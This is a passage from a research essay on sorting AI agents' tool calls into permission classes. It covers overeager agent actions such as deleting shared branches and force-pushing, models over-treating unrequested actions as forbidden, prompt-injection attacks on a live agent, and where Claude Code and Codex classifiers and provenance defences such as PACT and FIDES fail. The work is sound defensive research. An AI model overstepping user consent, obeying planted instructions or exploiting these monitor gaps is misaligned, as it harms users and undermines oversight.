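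It is less clear why the rule-setters approved 67 per cent of the overreach the assistant asked them about, when people who were asked about every action approved only 40 per cent. The stricter rule-setters may be missing from the 67 per cent figure because they chose "never", but that can't explain the overall gap in blocking, which includes everyone. Approving some of the overreach may not have been a mistake. Yan decided which actions went beyond the task, and 98 of the 109 people asked about phoning the airport were happy for the assistant to do it. Without that action, the approval rates are still 61 and 32 per cent.

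The experiment has other limits. It covered one scripted day, lasted about 11 minutes and put nobody's money or messages at risk. The groups were small, and Yan later recruited extra people for the standing-rules group alone, so not everyone was assigned at random. Among the 94 participants from the randomised phase, the gap was larger, at 25.0 points, but only 16 of them were in the standing-rules group. The designs also differed in several ways. Yan is the sole author, and nobody has yet repeated the result.

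The two studies support decision classes on test 2 (agreement) and count against them on test 3 (uniform treatment). I put more weight on the 66 split answers than on the 114 "ask" rules, because the rules may reflect caution as much as any fault in the categories.

 

Narrower categories would help with some of this. Yan suggests rules that depend on the recipient, the amount or the purpose. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports a survey of about 200 people. For travel, participants would always let an agent share calendar data in 43.9 per cent of cases, but files from a cloud drive, which held things like passport scans, in only 17.8 per cent. Splitting "travel" by tool therefore separates cases that people treat differently. But the answers about calendar data were still divided. In another 43.9 per cent of cases, participants agreed to share but wanted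 the agent to ask next time, and in the rest they refused.

### Agreeing on what to do

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) asked three computer-science students what an agent should do, whereas Yan's labellers said what a tool does. Each of 156 short scenarios gave an instruction, some context and one proposed call, such as moving a file to the bin. The students chose between acting, asking permission, requesting a missing fact and refusing. They had context that Yan's labellers lacked, but they agreed much less. Alpha was 0.437 across the four responses and 0.543 for the simpler choice between acting and not acting. All three students gave the same answer in 79 of the 156 scenarios.

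Other studies fall between these results. Shang and colleagues had three people judge whether an agent's next action was safe, after dropping some items for which several labels were defensible. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two product-operations professionals, who had a safety protocol to consult, labelled the behaviour of phone-operating agents as safe, unsafe or failed. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) compared an automated auditor with the majority view of human judges on whether an action broke a written policy. At the other extreme, Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, asked three people to mark where someone should interrupt a coding agent during a single run of 56 actions. No action was marked by all three.

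| Study | Question for the judges | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Yan | What can this tool do? | alpha 0.88 |
| *LatentRiskBench* | Does this action break the written policy? | kappa 0.88, auditor against people |
| *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* | Safe, unsafe or failed? | kappa, 95 per cent interval 0.69 to 0.85 |
| Shang and colleagues | Is this action safe? | alpha 0.759 |
| Pochampally | Should the agent act or hold back? | alpha 0.543 |
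| Modgil | Should someone interrupt here? | alpha 0.047 |

The judges, materials and statistics differ, so small differences between rows mean little. But agreement is highest when judges decide what a tool does or whether an action breaks a written rule, and lowest when they have to supply the standard themselves. *AgentBoundary* (2026) reports that people gave tool calls the same risk score 91.5 per cent of the time, but this raw percentage could be high simply because most of the calls were harmless.

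Differences in risk tolerance may explain some of the disagreement. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had an AI model judge 125 coding actions, most of them chosen to be difficult, in the roles of three different reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe and the "cautious" reviewer called 45 safe. Agreement among all three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. No people took part, so the study illustrates how disagreement can arise but doesn't measure how much real reviewers disagree.

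Pochampally also put the scenarios to ten models, which matched the students' majority answer between 50.6 and 73.4 per cent of the time. One systematic difference was that the models treated a missing request almost as a prohibition. When the user had not requested the action, every model's willingness to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points, while the students' votes for acting fell only from 81 to 53 per cent. Putting the same question in an equivalent format also changed one model's rate of choosing to act by 52.5 percentage points.

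A high score on such a test is also weak evidence that a model sorts actions for the right reasons. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a crude keyword rule that agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. But the rule gave different answers in only nine of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important feature, such as whether the user could undo the action.

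The models did far better when written policies determined the right answer in each case. Pochampally gave three of them such policies, and their accuracy, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask, was between 97.3 and 100 per cent. All six of their errors were unnecessary questions to the user, prompted by details, such as a legal hold, that the written rule had not told them to consider.

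## What happened when a coding agent's permissions were built on action classes?

In March 2026 Anthropic gave a model a written list of dangerous actions and let it approve or block the tool calls of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In August the company made this system, called auto mode, the default on its individual and team plans. During those months it published error rates and rewrote many of the rules, so we can see fairly well where a list of action classes worked and where it was not enough on its own.

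Before auto mode, Claude Code asked users for permission to run commands or change files. Users who tired of the prompts could switch them off or confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users accepted 93 per cent of the prompts. Anthropic also logged incidents in which the agent had gone too far. In one, it misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a shared server. Anthropic calls this behaviour "overeager", meaning that the agent is trying to help but takes a step the user wouldn't have approved.

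Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might still allow some risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or if the classifier had too little information about the user's systems. Both problems appeared in later tests.

### Three tiers

Auto mode sorts tool calls into three tiers. The first covers a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and any commands the user has pre-approved. These calls run without review. The second covers edits to files inside the project folder, which also run without review because the user can inspect them afterwards through version control. The third covers everything else, including web requests, connected tools and shell commands, which are typed instructions that can start almost any program. A second model, the classifier, decides whether each call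 in this tier may run.

The classifier works from more than twenty block rules, which Anthropic sorts into four groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Destroy or exfiltrate | mass-delete cloud storage; send internal data outside the company |
| Degrade security | disable logging; change the agent's own permissions |
| Cross trust boundaries | run code from an outside source; search for usable credentials |
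| Bypass review or affect others | release software to customers; alter jobs the agent didn't create |

An action that matches a rule can still go ahead. The classifier first checks a short list of exceptions, such as installing software packages that the project already declares, and then checks whether the user authorised the action. A general request isn't enough. For example, "Clean up old branches" doesn't authorise deleting branches from a shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

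The first two tiers are simple lists. In the third, an action's class alone no longer determines how it is treated, because two identical deletions can get different verdicts depending on what the user said beforehand.

### Judging effects

Anthropic tells the classifier to judge an action by what it would do. The wording of a shell command is a poor guide to its effect, because a deletion can appear in the command itself, in a script the agent wrote earlier, or as the last step of a chain. The classifier therefore evaluates a script's contents along with the command that runs it and treats a chain of commands as one action, which settles, for practical purposes, what counts as one decision.

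The same reasoning explains why auto mode sets aside some of the user's own rules. A user who is tired of prompts may pre-approve every command that starts Python. But a Python program can do nearly anything, so the class "Python commands" includes both adding up a column of figures and wiping a disk. Auto mode suspends rules that cover all shell commands or a whole interpreter (a program that runs code in a given language), and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run the project's tests. Anthropic concedes that its list of over-broad rules will never be complete. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one shell rule, and that many of these rules covered an interpreter.

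However, the classifier can only judge effects it infers from its inputs. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results, which may contain prompt injections, and the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision. Removing them also removes facts about the files and systems involved.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) shows how much those facts can matter. A standard command for rebuilding a program, `make clean && make`, deletes only temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command refers to. The researchers built 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asked for also destroys something, and paired each with a harmless task that has the same request and command. Auto mode left damage in 62.7 per cent of the dangerous tasks. This fell to 6.9 per cent when the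 researchers replaced its classifier with their own system, which runs each command in a restorable container and shows the reviewer what changed.

Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the classifier and another company's model as the agent, so these figures don't measure the product Anthropic's customers use. But no model can tell two cases apart if it receives the same input for both. Wu and colleagues also tested a version of their own system without the report of effects, and its reviewer blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless twins.

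### The March results

The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking, and the model then reasons at length about whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | false positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
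| 52 real overeager actions | false negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | false negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all of the needless blocks but lets more harmful actions through. The 17 per cent figure matters most because it comes from actions the agent really attempted. However, it represents only about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 per cent.

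In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The classifier correctly identifies the force-push but treats the user's request as permission for it. In other cases, it treats approval of one action as covering a similar one later. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

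These errors came mainly from misjudging what the user's words permitted. The model could identify the kind of action, much as Yan's labellers could identify what a tool does. Anthropic also tried a version that received only the tool calls, without the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for, as we would expect if actions in the same class call for different treatment depending on the user's instructions.

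*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test with 128 prompts that made the user's aim clear but left the exact target, the reach or the risk open. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 81.0 per cent of those that should have been stopped went through. The classifier reviewed 160 of the 253 actions, and even among these it missed 70.3 per cent of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult prompts, and they say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure of 17 per cent because the workload is so different.

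The other 93 actions were edits inside the project folder, which never reach the classifier. Anthropic exempts this class because such edits are usually easy to inspect and reverse. But Ji and colleagues' tasks involved running software systems as well as writing code, and some of these edits had consequences beyond the folder.

### Approval fatigue

Auto mode can make mistakes and still be better than the approval prompts it replaces, and Anthropic's case for making it the default rests on how badly people review those prompts. By August, users were approving 97 per cent of them. That figure alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most prompts concern harmless commands and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Stronger evidence is that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they evidently do object to some requests, but rarely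 to single commands.

Work from outside Anthropic also finds approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention as prompts pile up. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Automatic approval doesn't necessarily end supervision, though. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned it on more often and also interrupted the agent more often.

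Anthropic's main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers recruited through a research vendor. They worked with the agent in a test environment, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it never ran anything dangerous. The testers refused the command 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 that testers had approved, testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed, and both allowed 110.

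The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't fully explain the low refusal rate, because the testers were missing five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Perhaps they didn't understand the commands, or didn't much care what happened to a project that wasn't theirs. People who approved everyday actions one by one in Yan's experiment did much better.

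The commands were also "clearly dangerous", and we would expect a list of dangerous classes to work best on such commands. The 89 per cent therefore doesn't measure how well auto mode handles ambiguous consent, the main source of its errors in March. The August article doesn't give the number of harmless commands that auto mode blocked in the same sessions, or a new result for real overeager actions like the 52 tested in March.

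Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each one for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. I give this less weight than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Also, if the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, that mode's rate of serious harm will look lower.

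Anthropic is evaluating its own product here and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the article, Willison (2026) accepts that automatic review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation, especially of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

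### How context entered the rules

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about the environment, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic had never had access to some of those attacks, so the improvement didn't come only from memorising examples.

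Developers "push" code from their own machine to a repository, the shared store for a project. Pushing to the team's private repository is routine, but pushing the same code to a public one, which anyone can read, may leak it. Auto mode now also checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the push runs.

Another is whether a command would destroy unsaved work. The command `git reset --hard` returns a project to its last recorded version, so it destroys work only if the user has made edits since then. Claude Code now checks for such edits and passes the result to the classifier, which is the fix the deletion example needed.

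The rules also changed. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recorded some of the defaults on launch day, when the classifier blocked any push to a project's main branch because such a push skipped the usual review. By October, Anthropic allowed pushes to any branch of the repository the user was working in, except side branches whose names suggest that they publish or release software. The classifier judges those separately, and it still checks what a push contains. The default for pushes to the main branch thus went from "block" to "allow" in about seven months, which is the kind of change that test 4 (persistence) concerns.

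The list also grew, from twenty-odd rules in March to about 45 kinds of blocked action in Anthropic's *Permission modes* by November, though the two may not correspond one for one. Many of the November entries have conditions. For example, the agent may delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the session, but it needs explicit approval for a change to a shared computing cluster that would also affect other people's jobs. Deleting a temporary file by name is treated differently from deleting everything that matches a pattern.

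Anthropic also made the consent rules more exact. Telling the agent "you can force-push" doesn't lift the block, because the user has to name what makes the action dangerous, such as the branch it will overwrite. The approval then covers only that action unless the user says otherwise. Users can add restrictions in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will then block pushes that the default rules would allow.

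The classifier depends on customers to describe, in ordinary prose, which repositories, storage and websites they trust and which systems are sensitive. Until they do, it relies on rough guesses, such as treating a system with "prod" in its name as a live one. Anthropic's general list of classes therefore needs each customer's local knowledge to be usable, which supports the argument that lists work best in a narrow domain.

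### The categories that stayed absolute

Auto mode now separates soft denies, which an exception or the user's explicit consent can override, from hard denies, which neither can override. The built-in hard deny covers data exfiltration, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outsider. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denies.

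With a hard deny, the classifier no longer has to judge consent, which it often got wrong in March. The rule blocks all exfiltration, but whether an upload counts as exfiltration still depends on what the data are, where they are going and whether the company trusts that destination. Anthropic can treat every action in the class alike because the definition already includes so much of the context, but this also makes the class harder to apply.

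A few absolute rules need almost no context. Claude Code recognises commands that would delete an entire disk or a user's home folder, and no pre-approval rule can allow them. Hardly anyone wants an agent to do this, so the same decision suits nearly every case in any office, but these commands are only a tiny share of what an agent does.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar system for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem with manual approval in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. They report, for example, that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python".

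Codex's permissions are based on a boundary rather than a list of actions. The agent works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit those in a specified folder and run local commands without network access. Nobody reviews what it does there. If an action would reach outside the sandbox, such as contacting a website, a separate reviewing agent decides whether to allow it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and rejected 7. After four of the rejections, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped to ask the user, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

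| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | reading, edits in the project folder, narrow pre-approved commands | whatever the sandbox or the user's rules allow |
| What the reviewer receives | mainly the user's messages and the agent's tool calls | also the agent's visible messages and tool results |
| Whether consent can lift a block | yes, except for hard denies | yes, unless the policy rules it out |
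| After repeated blocks | returns to asking the user | stops the agent's current turn |

The sandbox leaves fewer decisions to classify, but the reviewer faces much the same questions about those that remain. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists sending secrets to untrusted destinations, probing for credentials, weakening security and irreversible destruction, which overlap heavily with Anthropic's four groups. Here too, the user's authorisation matters. OpenAI (2026), describing how its own staff use Codex, explains that the reviewer can approve even a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough. A user can also overrule a rejection, but only for one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer checks again.

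The reviewer caught 90.3 per cent of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour. This isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17 per cent miss rate, because OpenAI constructed its cases while Anthropic collected its own from real sessions. The reviewer also approved 99.1 per cent of real requests to leave the sandbox, but the rejections can't all be counted as false positives, since some were presumably right. Both companies were testing their own products, and Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security.

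Codex's coverage depends on where the workspace boundary lies. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tests happen inside the workspace, where the default settings don't require a review. Codex can therefore keep a mistake from spreading to other systems, but it may still delete the user's only copy of a file in the folder where it is allowed to write.

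## What do prompt-injection cases show about classifying tool calls?

An agent that sorts its user's email also reads messages from strangers, and the model receives them in the same stream of text as the user's instructions. This exposes the agent to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in material the agent reads during a task and the model follows them as though they came from the user. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) notes that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes security guidance for developers, ranks prompt injection as the top risk to applications built on language models.

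Prompt-injection attacks work through tools that the user wants the agent to have. The agent can send stolen data with the same `send_email` tool it uses to reply to a colleague, so these attacks directly test whether all calls in a class can be treated the same way.

Databases once had a similar weakness, because attackers could type commands into a form that expected a name. Programmers fixed it by setting the structure of each query before inserting the user's text. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) that this fix doesn't carry over to language models, because ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data. Training models to ignore planted instructions helps, but the paper cites a study in which attackers who knew how twelve published defences worked beat most of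 them more than 90 per cent of the time. Against Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, the attack success rate rose from 4.7 per cent with one attempt to 63.0 per cent with a hundred. Many developers have therefore added software outside the model that checks each tool call before it runs, and that software needs a rule for which calls to allow.

### Attacks on a live agent

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran the OpenClaw agent on a real server with working email, chat accounts and a small cryptocurrency wallet, all of which they controlled. In one test, an email described forwarding an inbox summary to an outsider as an approved workflow. In another, a stranger in a WhatsApp group told the agent to transfer cryptocurrency. Depending on the model, between 10.7 and 29.6 per cent of the 169 attacks achieved the attacker's goal.

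All 15 attacks through group chats worked on all five models, so a better model alone would probably not have stopped them. The researchers traced the problem partly to OpenClaw, which passed messages from anyone in the group to the model with the same marker as the user's own. Because the software recorded the wrong source, the attacker didn't have to disguise anything.

### The confused deputy

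Computer scientists knew of a version of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers using its compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to the folder where it kept usage statistics, and that folder contained the company's billing file. When a customer named the billing file as the destination, the operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

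The operating system treated all the compiler's writes to its own folder the same way. Those writes formed a uniform class while the compiler wrote only its statistics there, but the class also included writes to files that customers chose. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with two sets of permissions, the customer's and the company's, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given write. An agent that reads a stranger's web page and then sends mail from its user's account is in much the same position.

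Tymshare tried to fix its rules by refining the categories. Every clause that let programs open files in a new kind of situation created security holes in programs that had been safe, and every restriction broke legitimate programs. The last time Hardy wrote the conditions down, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". His eventual solution was for the customer to give the compiler a capability, a reference that both identifies the output file and permits writing to it. A customer without access to the billing file has no capability for it to give the compiler, so limiting access protects the file without any need to classify writes.

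### One web page, two emails

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page has to determine the body of the email, since that is the task, but it should have no say in who receives it. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, use this example to prove that a common kind of rule must fail. The proof compares two calls to `send_email(recipient, body)`:

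| Case | Source of the recipient | Source of the body | Right treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | user | web page | allow |
| Attack | web page | web page | block |

The theorem concerns what Fan and colleagues call a flat monitor. It labels each tool as sensitive or not, and it blocks a call to a sensitive tool if any argument falls below a minimum level of trust. There are three ways to set one up for `send_email`:

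1. The monitor doesn't count the tool as sensitive. It then allows every call, including the attack.
2. The monitor counts the tool as sensitive and requires more trust than a web page has. The body falls short in both cases, so the monitor blocks both, including the honest email.
3. The monitor counts the tool as sensitive but accepts material from web pages. Nothing falls short in either case, so it allows both, including the attack.

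Every flat monitor therefore produces a false positive or a false negative. The two calls belong to the same class, because the least trusted argument in each comes from a web page, but they need different treatments, so the class fails test 3 (uniform treatment). Asking the user would help only if they checked the recipient every time, and the experiments on approval prompts give little reason to expect that.

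A flat monitor goes wrong because it reduces the provenance of all the arguments to one value before it decides on the call, which loses the only difference between the two emails. The theorem does not show that a single verdict on a whole call must be wrong, and the remedy that Fan and colleagues propose also allows or blocks the whole call.

### Roles and levels of trust

The proposed remedy, PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts), gives each tool a contract that assigns every argument one of six roles. The role determines how much trust the argument needs.

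| Role | Examples | Usual minimum trust |
|---|---|---|
| Target | recipient, web address, file path, account | user |
| Command | shell command, query that changes data | user or trusted, depending on the tool |
| Credential | password, access token | trusted |
| Content | message body, summary, report | external |
| Selector | record number, filter | depends on the tool |
| Control | a setting such as "overwrite" | a cautious default |

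The four levels of trust, from highest to lowest, are "trusted" for constants set by the agent's own software, "user" for what the user typed, "tool output" for structured results from internal tools, and "external" for web pages, emails and retrieved files.

Every value carries a tag with the set of its sources, *O*, and its trust level, *τ*. When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their tags:

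*merge(⟨O₁, τ₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂)⟩*

When an agent combines two values, the result keeps all their sources and the lower of the two trust levels. For example, if the agent builds an email address from a name the user gave and a domain from a web page, the address is tagged external. Tags can also list checks that someone still has to carry out on a value.

Before a call runs, PACT checks that each argument has at least the minimum trust for its role, no forbidden source and no outstanding checks. If any argument fails, PACT blocks the call. In the legitimate email, the boss's address has user-level trust, which is enough for a target, and the summary has external trust, which is enough for content. In the attack, the recipient's address has only external trust, which is too low for a target, so PACT blocks the call.

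The set of sources stops an attacker from hiding where a value came from by passing it through several tools. If one tool fetches an address from a page and another reformats it, the result may count as tool output, but the page remains among its sources. In a controlled test, Fan and colleagues found that removing the set of sources reduced the share of attacks stopped from 100 to 80 per cent. Removing the roles instead reduced the share of harmless tasks allowed from 100 to 40 per cent.

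They also varied how finely the contracts divided a call, in cases where they supplied the correct provenance. Contracts that treated the call as one unit let 8.3 per cent of the harmless tasks through. Using a single threshold for all arguments, set by tool type, raised this to 58.3 per cent, and using separate roles raised it to 100 per cent. Every version stopped all the attacks, so the finer classes removed false positives without adding false negatives.

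### CaMeL and FIDES

Two earlier systems, both from 2025, also track provenance. They build on Willison's idea that one model should plan and call tools without reading untrusted material, while another reads that material but has no tools.

In CaMeL, the planning model writes a program based on the user's request. An interpreter runs the program, tags each value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks these tags when a value reaches a tool. The drawback is that the plan cannot change in response to what the tools return (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*).

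*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible system built at Microsoft. FIDES hides untrusted results in named variables. The planning model can put the variable for a web page's summary into an email without reading the summary. It can also open the variable, but the software then treats the model's whole context as untrusted and blocks most consequential calls after that. As a middle option, the planning model can ask a second model whether an email contains a meeting request and accept only "yes" or "no". An attacker may control that answer, but it is too short to contain an instruction.

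Fan and colleagues group both systems with defences that judge a whole call at once, which understates what FIDES can do. Costa and colleagues had already described a rule for sending messages that requires a trusted recipient but allows an untrusted body. Their experiments, however, used a coarser rule that checked only the label on the decision to make the call, not the labels on its arguments. The theorem therefore rules out a simplified version of FIDES, but the full design can distinguish the two emails.

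FIDES also covers a case that PACT leaves out. Suppose a web page persuades the agent to call `empty_bin()`, which takes no arguments. PACT has no arguments to check, and Fan and colleagues exclude attacks that work by influencing which tool the agent chooses. FIDES would block the call because the agent decided to make it after reading untrusted text.

### How well the checks work

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. It also includes injected goals, such as sending money to the attacker. When Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an unprotected agent and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies on. But FIDES completed 41 to 59 per cent of the tasks, depending on the setting, while the unprotected agent completed 70 to 99 per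 cent.

Fan and colleagues first tested PACT on 17 cases like the two emails, with the correct provenance supplied. PACT got all 17 right. CaMeL blocked six of the nine harmless actions, while FIDES blocked three of them and missed five of the eight attacks. Fan and colleagues wrote the simplified versions of CaMeL and FIDES used in this test, and built the cases around the distinction that PACT draws. The result confirms that the rule works when provenance is known, but is weak evidence of how the full systems compare.

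They then ran AgentDojo with software that worked out the roles and provenance automatically. On the three models they describe as the strongest, PACT and CaMeL both stopped all 27 injected goals, and PACT completed 8 to 16 percentage points more of the tasks than CaMeL.

| Model | Attacks stopped with no defence | Tasks completed with no defence | With CaMeL | With PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 26 of 27 | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
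| Qwen2.5-72B | 26 of 27 | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24 of 27 | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |

The perfect security score is limited evidence that PACT works, because these models stopped nearly all the attacks without any defence. Even a system that let through 5 per cent of attacks would have about a one-in-four chance of stopping 27 in a row (0.95 to the 27th power). For the two weaker models, the paper gives PACT's score as 96.3 per cent in one place and 100 per cent in another.

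The lead over CaMeL may also depend on the model. Narisetty and colleagues report that, in tests by CaMeL's developers, OpenAI's o3 completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks under attack with CaMeL and 84 per cent without it, a far smaller loss than in the table. Costa and colleagues likewise found that a stronger reasoning model made better use of FIDES's variables.

Most deployed agents ask a person before they do anything consequential, so comparing a protected agent with an unsupervised one may be the wrong test. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that an agent could finish without asking. With the model o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential call finished 24.3 per cent of them. FIDES, which asked only when a call broke its policy, finished 50.1 per cent, and a version whose planner was given the policies in advance finished 59.1 per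 cent. This last version can also ask the user to approve a document instead of a call. If an email contains ten jobs, the user approves the email once and the agent does all ten. Provenance labels can therefore move many calls from "ask" to "allow", provided the labels are right.

Attackers who know the rules might still find a way past them, and few researchers have tested this. Narisetty and colleagues ran such a test on Progent, which checks tool names and arguments against rules a model writes for each task. With a small open model, Progent cut attack success from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack designed to mislead the model that writes the rules succeeded no more often, at 2.6 per cent. The agent also completed fewer tasks, 27.1 per cent instead of 45.2. The researchers caution that they tried only one type of hand-written attack, and that its softer wording may have made the agent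 less likely to obey it.

### The same proof, one level down

The theorem shows that classes of whole tool calls can be too coarse. It doesn't count against classification in general, because PACT does better by sorting each call's arguments into six roles, which are also classes. These roles can be too coarse as well.

In the earlier example, an agent copies a supplier's account number from an emailed bill that may be genuine or forged. Either way, the account number has the same role (target) and the same provenance (an external email). PACT's usual contract blocks both payments, while a looser contract that accepts account numbers from emails allows both. Any rule based only on role and provenance must therefore get one of them wrong, for the same reason that a flat monitor fails on the two emails.

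PACT lets a trusted procedure clear a value that has failed a check. For instance, a company could compare the account number with its register of suppliers and accept it if they match. This works because the register supplies a fact that neither the role nor the provenance contains. The same kind of local knowledge made narrow lists workable for code releases and file deletions, and someone has to provide it for each such case.

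Cases like this are common in some kinds of work. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent has to see what its tools return before it can choose its next step. It has to in 44 per cent of the banking tasks and 43 per cent of the Slack tasks, but in only 5 per cent of the office tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks the resulting payments, as its designers intended, but a user who wanted the bill paid would count that as a failure.

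Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that defences and benchmarks largely overlook tasks that require the agent to act on outside material. They built a benchmark that includes such tasks and tested eight defences, and none combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low delay. If a benchmark seldom includes these tasks, a defence can score well by ignoring outside material. The completion rates on AgentDojo may therefore overstate how much everyday work agents can still do with these defences.

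### Errors in the labels

Even where role and provenance would be enough to classify a tool call, software has to determine both correctly. On 20 real tools, PACT's automatic labelling got the role right 87.1 per cent of the time and the provenance right 77.4 per cent. If these errors were independent, both labels would be right for about 67 per cent of arguments (0.871 × 0.774). Many of the errors only cause needless blocks, because PACT defaults to the cautious label when the evidence is unclear, but giving a tool's output too much trust is more dangerous.

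Some roles are hard to assign because the same argument name has different functions in different tools. An argument called `query` may be the text of a web search, a filter for selecting records, or a command that changes a database. The problem of agreement (test 2) therefore applies to arguments too.

In a simulation of PACT, random mistakes in assigning roles did less damage than systematic ones. With half of all roles assigned at random, PACT still stopped 88 per cent of attacks, helped by additional global rules. It stopped only 40 per cent when every target was treated as content. A dishonest toolmaker could try to cause this error by describing a recipient field as ordinary text, because PACT drafts its contracts partly from each tool's own description. Fan and colleagues assume in their proofs that the contracts are correct, which matters for tools that anyone can publish.

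When there are few tools, people can remove much of this risk by writing or checking the contracts themselves. In a week-long trial with 15 tools, setting up the contracts took 75 minutes. PACT then blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 harmless calls. The trial was small, but it suggests that argument classes, like decision lists, are easiest to keep accurate in a narrow setting.

Provenance is harder to check by hand because it changes with every call. An ordinary log may show that an agent fetched a page and later sent an email, but, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out, it doesn't show whether the recipient came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning. Software that observes only tool inputs and outputs can only infer what happened inside the model. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes a different architecture that would carry the origin of text through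 the model.

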